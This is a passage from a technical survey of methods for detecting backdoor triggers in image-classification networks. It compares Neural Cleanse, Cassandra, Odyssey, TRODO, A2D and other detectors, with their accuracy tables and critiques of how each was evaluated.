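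AEVA also needs many queries. With ten classes and 40 images per class, it runs 3,600 searches, one for each combination of an image and a wrong class. Each gradient estimate uses 200 random perturbations, so one estimate per search takes 720,000 queries in total. With 100 classes, the total is about 79 million.

### A better optimiser finds smaller triggers

The smallest mask that a search finds gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one that exists. Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), showed how loose that limit can be. They searched for a pattern that would make a clean ImageNet network classify loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. Neural Cleanse produced one that changed about 27,000 pixels, more than half the image, and worked on 28% of new turtle photographs. Their own method found one that changed 822 pixels and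 worked on 70%.

The pixel counts somewhat overstate the difference, because Neural Cleanse minimises the sum of the mask values, not the number of nonzero values. A mask with 27,000 values of 0.05 has a sum of only 1,350. But the small values did contribute to the attack, since the success rate of the Neural Cleanse pattern fell to 22% when Tao and colleagues kept only the 822 largest changes.

They attribute this to the multiplication of the mask by the pattern. Let m be the mask value at a pixel, p the pattern value, x the original pixel value, and g the gradient of the loss at that pixel of the altered image. The gradient for the mask is then g(p − x), and the gradient for the pattern is gm, so each depends on the current value of the other. Where the mask is close to zero, the pattern's gradient gives almost no information about which colour would work, and without a useful colour, raising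 the mask does little to reduce the loss. The search can then end with slight changes to many pixels.

Tao and colleagues replaced the mask with two variables for each colour value of a pixel, one for brightening and one for darkening. An S-shaped function turns each variable into a change. Because the curve is flat at both ends, the changes tend to settle at either zero or the maximum. The penalty adds up the changes over all pixels. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, this method needed 39 pixels to turn aeroplanes into dogs with 83% success. Neural Cleanse used 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels and reached 66%.

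The outlier test depends on the gap in pattern size between the target class and the other classes. A search that finds a smaller pattern for the target class also finds smaller ones for the others, so it does not necessarily improve detection. Tao and colleagues put their optimiser into K-Arm, a detector built on the Neural Cleanse search, and tested it on 300 TrojAI networks. Accuracy on polygon triggers rose by two percentage points, from nearly 90%.

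### Triggers that escape the size test

The most direct way to evade the test is to use a large trigger. In the ten-class example, the test would miss the target class if its smallest mask had a norm of 87 instead of 20. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in their traffic-sign network, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and the test began to fail once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was about 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for the YouTube faces. It was higher for the faces because clean classes usually have larger masks when there are more classes.

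AEVA reached its limit sooner, working on Tiny ImageNet's 64-pixel-wide images only when the trigger was smaller than 14 by 14 pixels, or about 5% of the image. A larger trigger spreads the perturbation over more pixels, which lowers its peak.

Planting backdoors for several target classes hides each backdoor from the outlier test. If five of the ten masks in the example had a norm of 20 and the other five stayed at 100 or more, the median would fall to 60, the scaled MAD would rise to 59, and the small masks would score 0.7. In practice, Neural Cleanse failed with fewer than half the classes targeted, at more than three of ten digits and more than eight of 43 traffic signs. The search still recovered the triggers, and all their masks were smaller than those of the clean classes. AEVA worked with up to two target classes out of ten.

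A trigger that affects only one source class also violates the search's assumption that a small mask can redirect every image. Wang and colleagues instead searched separately for each pair of source and target class. This worked on one handwritten-digit network, but it multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

Filters are harder to reproduce with a mask, because a mask puts the same colours on every picture. A mask can imitate a simple tint by mixing a little of one colour into every pixel, but it would then cover the whole image and hardly stand out as small. Even for additive perturbations, Zhang, Mian and colleagues found with Cassandra that the L1 norm alone can miss the target class.

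With warps and sample-specific triggers, the search can succeed only if the network also responds to some fixed pattern. Tao and colleagues' optimiser succeeded on four public networks trojaned with WaNet, giving outlier scores between 2.25 and 3.15, all above the cut-off. Neural Cleanse gave scores between 1.03 and 1.74 and missed all four. Inspection suggested that the networks had learned low-level features such as curly lines, which a small pattern can reproduce.

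### Generating triggers with a diffusion model

Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) dropped both the mask and the size test in *DISTIL*. They argue that searching over raw pixels often finds an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which also works on clean networks. DISTIL instead searches the images that a diffusion model can produce. A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step.

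At each of 50 steps, DISTIL steers the generator towards pictures that raise the suspect network's probability for a target class and lower it for a source class. It also adds random noise at every step, to disrupt patterns that depend on very precise pixel values. If the network assigns the finished picture to the target class with a probability of at least 0.95, the picture becomes a candidate trigger. DISTIL then adds it to new images of the source class and computes

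score = average of (probability of the target class − probability of the source class).

The network's score is the highest score over all pairs of classes. DISTIL therefore measures how well a perturbation transfers to new images, as TOP does. It has no L1 penalty, and it needs clean images to score the trigger but not to generate it.

Mirzaei and colleagues compared the detectors on networks from BackdoorBench, a public collection of trojaned models. The table shows the share of networks that each detector classified correctly on CIFAR-10.

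| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Tao and colleagues | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 76.4% | 74.0% | 94.9% |
| Blended | 65.2% | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| WaNet (warp) | 63.7% | 52.5% | 84.4% |
| Input-aware (sample-specific) | 58.1% | 56.2% | 93.2% |
| SSBA (sample-specific) | 66.1% | 61.2% | 90.3% |

Both methods that look for small patterns did best on patches. The 52.5% for WaNet also casts doubt on Tao and colleagues' earlier success with four such networks, which were too few to establish a detection rate.

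K-Arm, which searches for small patterns, remained competitive with DISTIL on TrojAI networks. It classified 91.3% of networks correctly in round 0, 90.0% in round 1 and 82.0% in round 3, compared with 83.1%, 82.9% and 78.4% for DISTIL. DISTIL did better in rounds 2, 4 and 11, with 80.4% against K-Arm's 61.7% in round 11. Much of DISTIL's accuracy came from its diffusion model. When Mirzaei and colleagues optimised the same objective directly over pixels, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 60.5% in round 4 and from 80.4% to 57.4% in round 11.

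It is unclear how much these methods improve on Neural Cleanse, because its measured accuracy varies so much between papers. On CIFAR-10 networks with patch triggers, Neural Cleanse judged 60% correctly in the DL-TND experiments, 76% in DISTIL's and 95% in AEVA's. The three teams used different networks and settings, and Neural Cleanse's search depends so heavily on its optimiser that unsuitable settings can greatly lower its measured accuracy.

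## Detectors that use dense perturbations instead

TOP and Neural Cleanse favour changes to a few pixels, which suits patch triggers. Other detectors use dense perturbations, which change nearly every pixel by a small amount. If these detectors find trojans equally well, sparsity is useful for some triggers but not essential.

Some triggers are easier to find with a dense perturbation. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) describes two faint triggers, a sparse one with an L2 norm of 0.6 and a whole-image one with an L2 norm of 0.2. The whole-image trigger changes colour values by only about 0.005 each, so it must change about 1,500 of them, giving it an L1 norm of about 7.8. A search with an L2 budget of 0.5 could reproduce it, but one with an L1 budget of 5 could not. If the sparse trigger changed 12 values equally, its L1 norm would be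 2.1, which is within the L1 budget, but its L2 norm of 0.6 exceeds the L2 budget.

### Cassandra

Cassandra, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, computes universal perturbations and trains a classifier to recognise those that come from trojaned networks. It works as follows:

1. Divide the clean images into ten batches.
2. For each batch, compute one universal perturbation with an L2 limit and one with an L∞ limit. The algorithm repeatedly pushes images towards the nearest decision boundary and combines the changes, until the perturbation fools 80% of the images or the iterations run out.
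3. Pass each perturbation through an image-recognition network, which converts its appearance into a list of numbers. A smaller network does the same for the 50-by-50 window with the largest changes, where something like the trigger might appear.
4. Add the perturbation's attack difficulty, defined below.
5. Feed all these numbers to a classifier trained on many clean and trojaned networks, and average its ten probabilities.

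Attack difficulty is the ratio

γ = E / S,

where E is the perturbation's L1 norm and S is the share of images it fools. The ratio is useful because the search can overshoot its 80% target. Suppose one perturbation has a norm of 400 and fools 80% of images, while another has a norm of 450 and fools 95%. Their attack difficulties are 500 and 474, so the second network counts as easier to attack even though its perturbation is larger. The correction is rough, since the share of fooled images need not rise in proportion to the norm.

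Zhang and colleagues tested Cassandra on 900 handwritten-digit (MNIST) networks they had made themselves, and on TrojAI's rounds 0 and 1. Round 0 has 200 networks of the same kind as those in round 1.

| Networks | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.4% | 76.6% |
| TrojAI round 0 | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| TrojAI round 1 | 92.0% | 74.0% |

On the networks NIST withheld in round 0, Cassandra had an AUC of 0.98 and a cross-entropy of 0.16. It also generalized to a new trigger pattern on MNIST. When trained on one of two patterns and tested on the other, it scored less than two percentage points lower than when trained and tested on the same pattern.

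Much of this accuracy does not come from measuring sensitivity. The next table gives results on round 0 with and without attack difficulty.

| Perturbations | Without attack difficulty | With attack difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One L∞ perturbation | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Ten L∞ perturbations | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Ten L∞ and ten L2 perturbations | 85.0% | 92.5% |

The classifier was 85% accurate when it used only the perturbations' appearance. Adding attack difficulty raised accuracy by 5 to 7.5 points, but no test used attack difficulty alone, so it is unclear how well it would work by itself. Adding L2 perturbations to L∞ ones made no difference when the classifier used only appearance, and raised accuracy by 2.5 points, or about five networks out of 200, when it also used attack difficulty.

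In the 2021 journal version, Zhang and colleagues dropped the separate window, trained one network on L2 perturbations and another on L∞ perturbations, and averaged their outputs. They also added a version that needs no clean images. It starts from random noise and searches for a perturbation that strongly activates every layer of the network. Its accuracy was close to the main version's.

The journal version also reports that Cassandra's accuracy fell by between 6% and 15% on average, depending on the dataset, when the test networks had a different architecture from the training networks. A likely reason is that a perturbation's appearance depends on the architecture as well as on the trojan.

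### Why the L1 norm missed the target class

After Cassandra classifies a network as trojaned, it searches for the target class. It attacks the network once for each class and applies an outlier test to the attack difficulties. In a five-class example from TrojAI, this test identified the correct class, while the same test on the L1 norms alone failed. Zhang and colleagues present this as a weakness of the L1 norm, which Neural Cleanse uses.

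However, the L1 norm is almost useless with their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step and changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. A TrojAI image has 150,528 values, so a step of 0.01 gives an L1 norm of about 1,505 whichever class the attack aims for. The norms can differ only where a gradient is exactly zero or a pixel value reaches its minimum or maximum. Attack difficulty therefore depends almost entirely on the success rate, which differs between classes.

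By contrast, Neural Cleanse holds the success rate nearly constant, so the size of the mask is the informative measurement. The comparison therefore shows that a norm means little without a success rate, but it does not show that the L1 norm is a poor measure of a trigger.

Identifying the target class also depended heavily on detecting the trojan first. The outlier test alone identified the target class with between 70.0% and 76.1% accuracy on the three sets of networks. Accuracy rose to between 88.1% and 94.7% when Zhang and colleagues combined the test with Cassandra's prediction of whether the network was trojaned.

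### Odyssey

In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) built a public collection of 3,460 networks, about half of them clean, and used it to look for general effects of trojans. The networks classify MNIST, Fashion MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. In some trojaned networks, the trigger maps every class to one target class, and in others it maps each class to a different target.

They first measured each network's margin, the average L2 distance from a clean image to the nearest decision boundary.

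| Networks | Clean | One target class | A different target for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 0 | 5.73 | 3.44 | None in this set |
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 |

Trojans with one target class reduced the margin on all four sets, as the sensitivity hypothesis predicts, but the reduction ranged from 40% on TrojAI networks to under 3% on CIFAR-10. Trojans with many targets increased the margin on two of the three sets that included them. Edraki and colleagues suggest that the triggered images act as difficult training examples and push the boundary away from clean images. A detector that measured only the average L2 distance to the boundary would therefore miss many trojaned networks, or rank them as safer than clean ones.

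The detector instead relies on the direction of the perturbations. For each image, Edraki and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that reached the decision boundary, then examined how closely the directions of these perturbations agreed. They concluded that a trojan creates a dominant direction, along which a single perturbation changes the prediction for most images. The evidence is mixed. The 100 most important directions accounted for 3% more of the total variation in trojaned CIFAR-10 networks with many targets than in clean networks, but 2% less in those with one target.

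The detector has two stages:

1. Take a small set of clean images and find the shortest step from each to the nearest boundary. Scale every step to the same length, add them up, and scale the sum to a fixed L2 norm. Repeat from the perturbed images until the perturbation fools half of them, or ten times at most.
2. Add the resulting perturbation to the remaining clean images. Flag the network if it misclassifies at least half of them.

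Like TOP, this detector tests whether a perturbation transfers to new images, but it builds the perturbation from many images and does not make it sparse. On CIFAR-10 the perturbation has a norm of 10, about eleven times the average margin. A clean network can keep the same prediction on most images despite this perturbation because the nearest boundary lies in a different direction for each image.

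The detector correctly classified 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 66.8% for Neural Cleanse. It was less accurate on MNIST (86.4%), where it wrongly flagged about a fifth of clean networks, and on Fashion MNIST (85.3%), where it missed more than a quarter of trojaned ones. On TrojAI's rounds 0, 1 and 2, its accuracy was 85.0%, 83.4% and 73.0%.

Edraki and colleagues also tested the detector on three kinds of network that it might find harder:

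- **New filter triggers.** They trained 36 CIFAR-10 networks with Instagram-style filters as triggers. Accuracy was 96.9%, less than two points below the result for the main CIFAR-10 collection.
- **Noise in training.** They trained 160 clean and trojaned networks on images with added random noise, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes. Accuracy fell to 84.6%.
- **Adversarial training.** On TrojAI's round 3, accuracy was only 61.1%, the worst result.

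The filter result is encouraging for detectors that use dense perturbations, because a filter also changes the whole image. But the test did not include a sparse detector, so it is unclear whether density explains the result.

Edraki and colleagues attribute the round 3 result partly to having only five images per class to estimate the direction from. They used the same number in round 2, where accuracy was 12 points higher, so adversarial training probably caused much of the drop. They also suggest that this training changes the shape of the decision boundary, and that a trojan may not create the same dominant direction in such networks.

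The detector needs no training, but it does need a well-chosen perturbation size. The 2021 journal version of *Odyssey* gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 for five sizes:

| L2 norm of the perturbation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% |
| 7.5 | 76.1% |
| 10 | 98.7% |
| 12.5 | 69.4% |
| 15 | 60.7% |

The detector can't distinguish clean networks from trojaned ones if the perturbation is so small that it fools neither or so large that it fools both. Changing the size by a quarter lowered the detector's performance by between 22 and 29 points, although Edraki and colleagues describe it as not overly sensitive to its settings. A defender would need some networks known to be clean or trojaned to find the right size.

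### TRODO

TRODO (Mirzaei et al., NeurIPS 2024) measures sensitivity on images that belong to none of the network's classes. A classifier should have low confidence on these images. But a trojaned network has also learned to classify triggered images confidently, although nothing in the clean training data resembles them. Mirzaei and colleagues call the regions where triggered images lie "blind spots". When they added real triggers to unfamiliar images such as random noise, trojaned networks became much more confident than clean ones.

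TRODO looks for blind spots without knowing the trigger:

1. Distort clean images with three harsh transformations, such as stretching, rotating, and cutting and pasting parts. The results still share visual features with the training images.
2. Record the network's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class.
3. Run ten steps of PGD to raise the confidence as far as the budget allows.
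4. Average the increase over all the images, and flag the network if it exceeds a threshold.

TRODO doesn't need to search for a target class, because the attack can raise the probability of any class. A version called TRODO-Zero doesn't need clean images of the kind the network classifies. It uses distorted images from Tiny ImageNet, a general image collection.

Mirzaei and colleagues set the budget and threshold using a clean network of the same architecture, trained on other images. The budget is the smallest that raises this network's average confidence to 0.5. The threshold comes from the spread of the network's scores across images. That spread is a poor measure of how much the average score varies between clean networks, which determines the false alarm rate.

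The exact norm is uncertain. Mirzaei and colleagues specify an L2 limit, but their PGD steps use only the sign of each gradient entry, as L∞ attacks do. Their budget for one common architecture was 0.048. An L2 limit of that size would allow an average change of about a fifth of one brightness level per value in a CIFAR-10 image, so an L∞ limit seems more plausible. The perturbation would be dense under either norm.

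Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO on networks for five image datasets and eight trigger types. Each test used equal numbers of clean and trojaned networks, with 20 trojaned networks for each combination of dataset and trigger.

| Trigger | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy on any dataset |
|---|---|---|
| BPP (fewer colour levels) | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Blended | 92.7% | 75.8% |
| BadNets (patch) | 90.2% | 83.5% |
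| WaNet (warp) | 90.2% | 82.2% |
| Input-aware (sample-specific) | 90.2% | 82.9% |
| Color (shifted colours) | 88.8% | 80.4% |
| SIG (faint wave pattern) | 86.0% | 78.8% |
| SSBA (sample-specific) | 82.8% | 68.1% |

TRODO did best on one whole-image trigger, BPP, and worst on another, SSBA, with patches in between, so it does not simply favour whole-image triggers. Its results often varied more between datasets than between triggers. On blended triggers, for example, it scored 100% on MNIST and 75.8% on German traffic signs.

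TRODO's average accuracy across all triggers was 90.7% on ordinary networks with one target class and 87.3% on adversarially trained ones. TRODO-Zero scored 79.4% and 77.0%, and Mirzaei and colleagues report 55.0% and 49.4% for Neural Cleanse. With a different target for each class, TRODO scored 87.5% on ordinary networks and Neural Cleanse scored 23.1%. Half the networks were clean, so a detector that labeled every network clean would have scored 50%. The 23.1% suggests a problem with Neural Cleanse's settings or the scoring, which makes the size of TRODO's lead unreliable.

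TRODO's accuracy barely changed when the share of poisoned training data fell from 10% to 1%, but it depended strongly on the choice of unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 96.8% with photographs from the STL-10 dataset and 78.7% with pictures of clothes from Fashion MNIST. For MNIST networks, it was 70.9% with STL-10 and 94.6% with Fashion MNIST, so the unfamiliar images need to resemble the training data for TRODO to work well.

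An attacker who knows about TRODO can also weaken it. Mirzaei and colleagues trained trojaned networks to respond similarly to unfamiliar images before and after adversarial perturbation. TRODO's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 75.9% on ordinary networks with many targets, and from 90.7% to 87.1% on ordinary networks with one target.

### Adversarial training in TrojAI

Mirzaei and colleagues' own adversarially trained networks were a mild test because they were trained with an L∞ budget of 2/255, half the smallest budget NIST used in round 3. Comparing TrojAI's rounds 2 and 3 gives a stronger test, since adversarial training was the main difference between them. The table includes Mirzaei and colleagues' results for K-Arm, which searches for small masks.

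| Detector | Perturbation | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssey | Dense | 73.0% | 61.1% |
| TRODO | Dense | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| K-Arm | Sparse | 76.0% | 79.0% |

TOP's AUC also changed little between the two rounds. If adversarial training hid trojans mainly from dense attacks, both dense detectors, Odyssey and TRODO, should have done much worse in round 3, but only Odyssey did.

The difference between the two detectors may come from the images they perturb. Adversarial training makes a network resist changes to its training images, and Odyssey's detector perturbs images of the same kind. TRODO starts from images unlike the training data, and Mirzaei and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks remain easy to attack on such images. The choice of starting image may matter as much as the perturbation norm.

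### Data, access and cost

All of these detectors normally need white-box access, but their other requirements differ.

| Detector | Clean images | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| TOP | A small set | At least one clean and one trojaned, for calibration |
| Neural Cleanse | A small set | None |
| Cassandra | 500, or none in the second version | Hundreds of clean and trojaned ones, for training |
| Odyssey | 5 to 40 per class | Some known examples, to choose the perturbation size |
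| TRODO | A small set, or none for TRODO-Zero | One clean network of each architecture |

The dense detectors are faster than Neural Cleanse. On TrojAI networks, Zhang and colleagues measured 300 seconds per network for Cassandra and 1,432 for Neural Cleanse. In round 2, where networks had up to 25 classes, Mirzaei and colleagues measured 107 seconds for TRODO, 1,743 for K-Arm and more than 23,000 for Neural Cleanse. Cassandra and TRODO are faster mainly because they attack without choosing a target class, while Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every class, rather than because their perturbations are dense. TOP also attacks without choosing a target, using sparse perturbations, although its restarts and multiple budgets add to its running time.

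### Does sparsity matter?

No published study appears to change the norm while keeping the rest of the detector and the test networks the same. Cassandra's comparison of L∞ perturbations with a combination of L∞ and L2 comes closest, but both are dense. A direct test would run TOP on the same networks with L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, after choosing the best budget for each norm on a separate set of networks.

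The existing results show that sparsity is not necessary for detecting patches. Cassandra's AUC on round 0 was 0.98, while TOP's was 0.87 on round 1, which has the same kind of networks and polygon triggers. This difference does not show that dense perturbations are better, because Cassandra also has a classifier that learned to recognize perturbations from trojaned networks, while TOP uses only how well perturbations transfer. A fair comparison would have to give sparse perturbations to a classifier like Cassandra's, or test dense ones with TOP's simpler score.

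## Whether detectors work on trigger types they were not built on

A defender does not know what kind of trigger an attacker has chosen, so a detector also has to work on triggers that its developers did not plan for. It can fail on these for several reasons. The changes it makes to images may be unable to reproduce the trigger. For example, a search for small patches cannot produce a sepia tint. Its threshold may be too high, so it misses trojaned networks even though they score above clean ones. If it includes a classifier trained on example networks, that classifier may have learned signs that only the triggers in those networks leave.

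AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a detector with a high AUC and a low accuracy mainly needs a different threshold. A detector that is itself a trained classifier needs a separate test, in which it is trained on networks with one trigger type and tested on networks with another, while the probe, architecture and dataset stay the same. Its results should be compared with those of a second classifier trained on the trigger type used in the test, because some triggers are hard to detect even for a classifier trained on them.

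### Searches that cannot imitate the trigger

Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested the detectors Neural Cleanse and ABS on five triggers in *BEAGLE*. Each test used 20 trojaned and 20 clean networks. ABS looks for neurons that a backdoor may have taken over, then searches for a trigger that activates them strongly. One setting searches for patches and another for filters, which it represents as a linear transformation of the image.

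| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | ABS, patch setting | ABS, filter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that affects every class | 88% | 93% | 80% |
| Patch that affects one class | 53% | 83% | 58% |
| Nashville filter | 55% | 68% | 90% |
| Toaster filter | 45% | 58% | 60% |
| WaNet (warp) | 65% | 65% | 55% |

Switching ABS from its patch setting to its filter setting raised its accuracy on the Nashville filter by 22 points and lowered it on one-class patches by 25. Neither setting worked on the Toaster filter. Nashville changes the values in one colour channel, which a linear transformation can copy, but other filters have more complicated effects. A search designed for filters may therefore cover only some of them.

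Cheng and colleagues write that the filter setting cannot detect patches, yet it classified 80% of networks correctly when the patch affected every class. This may be because TrojAI's polygons have a single colour, so shifting a whole picture towards that colour could be enough to activate the backdoor. TOP's adversarial filters also detected some networks with polygon triggers.

ABS seems to give similar results regardless of who runs it. On CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues measured accuracies of 85% for blended triggers, 58% for WaNet and 50% for SIG, the faint wave pattern. Fares and Nandakumar's *Supplementary Material for Attack To Defend* gives 87%, 62.5% and 50% for the same triggers.

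A common response is to run several searches and flag a network if any of them finds a working trigger. This requires listing the possible triggers in advance, and each extra search raises the chance of a false alarm.

BEAGLE instead adapts a search to a trigger type by studying captured examples:

1. Take ten triggered images from each of several trojaned networks, and separate each image into a clean picture and a trigger.
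2. Group similar triggers, and measure properties such as their size and position.
3. Search new networks for triggers, with a penalty on any whose properties fall outside the usual range.

TrojAI's polygons averaged 1,317 pixels, with a standard deviation of 284. The penalty applied to any trigger that differed in size from the average by more than about one standard deviation.

With these adapted searches, accuracy on the five triggers rose to between 88% and 98%. On TrojAI's round 2, with polygon and filter triggers combined, the standard version of ABS missed 276 of 552 trojaned networks, and the adapted version missed 85. False alarms rose only from 34 to 44 of 552 clean networks.

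Reusing the captured triggers directly worked less well. When Cheng and colleagues applied them to images and fed those images to new networks, they correctly identified 83% and 80% of networks for the two filters but only 60% and 55% for the patches. Each filter is the same in every network that uses it, while the patches varied in shape, colour and position.

The adapted searches show how much it helps to know the trigger type. They do not solve the problem when the type is unknown, because BEAGLE requires triggered images and a defender who has never seen the attack has none.

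### Scores that fall below the threshold

ABS flags a network if the trigger it recovers redirects at least 88% of test images. Cheng and colleagues report the average share redirected in trojaned and clean networks, which helps readers tell whether detection errors come from a poor threshold or a poor probe. The next table gives three of their results for the standard version of ABS. The reflection trigger looks like a reflection in a pane of glass.

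| Dataset and trigger | Average in trojaned networks | Average in clean networks | Trojaned networks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs, reflection | 84% | 74% | 24 of 30 |
| German traffic signs, SIG | 68% | 70% | 30 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 42% | 20% | 25 of 30 |

For the reflection trigger, the threshold caused much of the error. The scores had standard deviations of 5 points for trojaned networks and 7 for clean ones. If both sets were roughly normal, the AUC would be about 0.88, even though the accuracy was only 58%. For SIG, no threshold would have helped, because the clean networks scored slightly higher than the trojaned ones.

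WaNet falls between these cases. The five networks that ABS caught must each have scored at least 88%, so the other 25 averaged about 31%. Clean networks averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of only 4 points, so a lower threshold would probably have caught some of the 25.

Changing the probe also changes the scores of clean networks. On the same WaNet networks, BEAGLE's adapted search raised the average score of trojaned networks from 42% to 94% and that of clean networks from 20% to 80%. Cheng and colleagues explain that their more flexible search also tends to find ordinary adversarial perturbations. The old threshold still worked, with three trojaned networks missed and one false alarm, but the clean scores had moved much closer to it.

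### Classifiers trained on example networks

MNTD (meta neural Trojan detection) comes from *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019). It does not try to reconstruct a trigger or to find a small perturbation. It learns a set of images to which clean and trojaned networks respond differently:

1. Train 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned example networks on a small dataset.
2. Start with ten images of random noise, submit them to every example network, and join each network's ten outputs into one list of numbers.
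3. Train a small classifier to tell from this list whether a network is trojaned. Adjust the ten images at the same time, so that the outputs become more informative.
4. Submit the finished images to the suspect network and classify its outputs.

The last step needs only black-box access and takes a few milliseconds. Preparation took about 14 hours for handwritten digits, most of it spent training the example networks.

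MNTD's developers drew the triggers for the example networks at random. About 80% were patches from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels, and the rest were faint patterns covering the whole image. They then tested the classifier on five trigger shapes that were not in its training data, including an apple, a heart and a diagonal line. On CIFAR-10, the AUCs for these shapes ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, compared with 0.92 for ordinary patches and 0.95 for whole-image patterns. On handwritten digits, the AUCs for the new shapes were all at least 0.97.

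The new shapes are a fairly easy test because they change more pixels than the training patches but fewer than the whole-image patterns, and the classifier was trained on both. The new shapes are also all fixed patterns. The developers did not test filters, warps or sample-specific triggers.

MNTD's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.99 both when the trigger made the network label each class as the next one, instead of labeling every class as a single target, and when the attacker edited the network's weights instead of poisoning the data. These results suggest that MNTD can detect backdoors with goals and methods outside its training set, at least when the trigger is a fixed pattern.

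In 2020, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues presented a similar detector, ULP, in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, which also learns up to ten images together with a classifier. They made 20 small patches and used ten for the training networks and the other ten for the test networks. With the best number of images, the AUC was 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.90 on three other datasets.

Even a change in patch size, which is much smaller than a switch from patches to warps, lowered ULP's AUC. On German traffic signs, Kolouri and colleagues got an AUC of 0.83 when they trained ULP on 7-by-7 patches and tested it on 5-by-5 ones, and 0.80 when they did the reverse. With five learned images and the same patch size in training and testing, the AUC was 0.88 for one architecture and 0.96 for another.

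*TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2023) uses the suspect network's gradients to generate images for each class. It starts with a random image and adjusts the pixels to minimize the network's score for that class, then does the same to maximize it. Penalties keep the images smooth. A trigger may leave traces in these images because adding it is an easy way to lower the score of every class except the target. A classifier trained on such images from clean and trojaned networks is then used to detect these traces.

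TRIGS had an AUC of 0.99 on Kolouri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, again with different patches for training and testing. When the suspect networks had a different architecture from the training networks, the AUC on a set of small photographs fell to about 0.8 to 0.9. Hussein and colleagues assume a small trigger throughout, so their results also concern new patches rather than new trigger types.

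### A2D

A2D (Attack To Defend), which Fares and Nandakumar published in 2024, has no classifier to train. It measures how much accuracy a network loses when someone attacks its input images:

S = (A_clean − A_attacked) / A_clean.

Dividing by the clean accuracy adjusts for differences in how good the networks are. For example, if two networks are both 30% accurate under attack, but one has a clean accuracy of 90% and the other 60%, their sensitivities are 0.67 and 0.50.

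A2D works without access to the suspect network's weights:

1. Train a reference network on a small set of clean images. Its architecture can differ from the suspect's.
2. Attack about 100 of these images using PGD with an L∞ limit, and increase the budget until the reference network gets nearly all of them wrong.
3. Submit the clean and attacked images to the suspect network, and compute S.
4. Flag the network if S exceeds a threshold. Fares and Nandakumar found that values between 0.6 and 0.7 worked on all their datasets.

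The attack uses the reference network's gradients, so it cannot search for the suspect network's backdoor. A2D therefore relies on trojaned networks being more easily fooled by perturbations made for another network. Fares and Nandakumar found that attacks and triggers affect many of the same neurons, but this supports A2D's assumption only indirectly, because they attacked the trojaned networks directly.

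The perturbations may also be very large. *Supplementary Material for Attack To Defend* gives a budget of 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and usually between 0.4 and 0.6 for German traffic signs, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.9 is 29 times the common budget of 8/255 and would let an attack turn a black pixel nearly white. PGD may not have used the full budget, because the reference network had trained on the attacked images and classified all of them correctly, which can make its gradients very small and the attack weak.

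When Fares and Nandakumar accepted a weaker attack on the reference network, the budget for traffic signs fell from 0.4 to 0.006 and A2D's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.1%. A2D's good results on traffic signs therefore depended partly on a budget far above the usual range for adversarial perturbations.

### A comparison over seven attacks

Fares and Nandakumar compared A2D with earlier detectors on seven attacks. The table gives accuracies for CIFAR-10. LC is a clean-label attack, and ISS is Li and colleagues' sample-specific trigger.

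| Trigger | MNTD | ULP | Neural Cleanse | Cassandra | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 68.9% | 62.3% | 74% | 91% | 93% |
| Blended | 68.7% | 59.2% | 66% | 85% | 86.6% |
| WaNet (warp) | 75% | 52.5% | 70% | 57.5% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 64.3% | Below 50% | 70% | 62% | 95% |
| LC | 57.2% | 69.4% | 50% | 85% | 95% |
| SIG | 62.5% | 50% | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| ISS | 71% | 53% | 50% | 55% | 100% |

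Cassandra was nearly as accurate as A2D on patches and blended triggers. It scored 85% on LC but only 55% to 62% on the other four attacks. Fares and Nandakumar attribute the low scores to Cassandra's trained classifier, which they say generalises poorly to stealthy attacks that were not in its training networks. A2D avoids this problem because it is not trained on trojaned networks.

The explanation is plausible, but it fits the other datasets less well. Cassandra's accuracy on WaNet was 57.5% for CIFAR-10, 87.5% for handwritten digits and 92.5% for traffic signs. If the classifier had failed only because the warp was unfamiliar, accuracy should have been low on all three. The comparison also included no version of Cassandra trained on the stealthier attacks, which would have shown whether its perturbations contained enough information to detect them.

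A2D's lead is uncertain, partly because Fares and Nandakumar ran the earlier detectors themselves. They tried to keep the same settings for every dataset, which they acknowledge may not suit all of them. They gave Cassandra 480 example networks and 100 clean images, although its developers had used 500 images.

A2D's threshold was chosen to minimise false alarms on the networks in the test. A real defender cannot do this, because they do not know which networks are clean. Minimising false alarms is also not enough to set a useful threshold, because a threshold that flags nothing produces no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the false detection rate was 6.8% for patches and blended triggers and 0% for the other five attacks, so either the threshold or the clean networks must have differed between tests.

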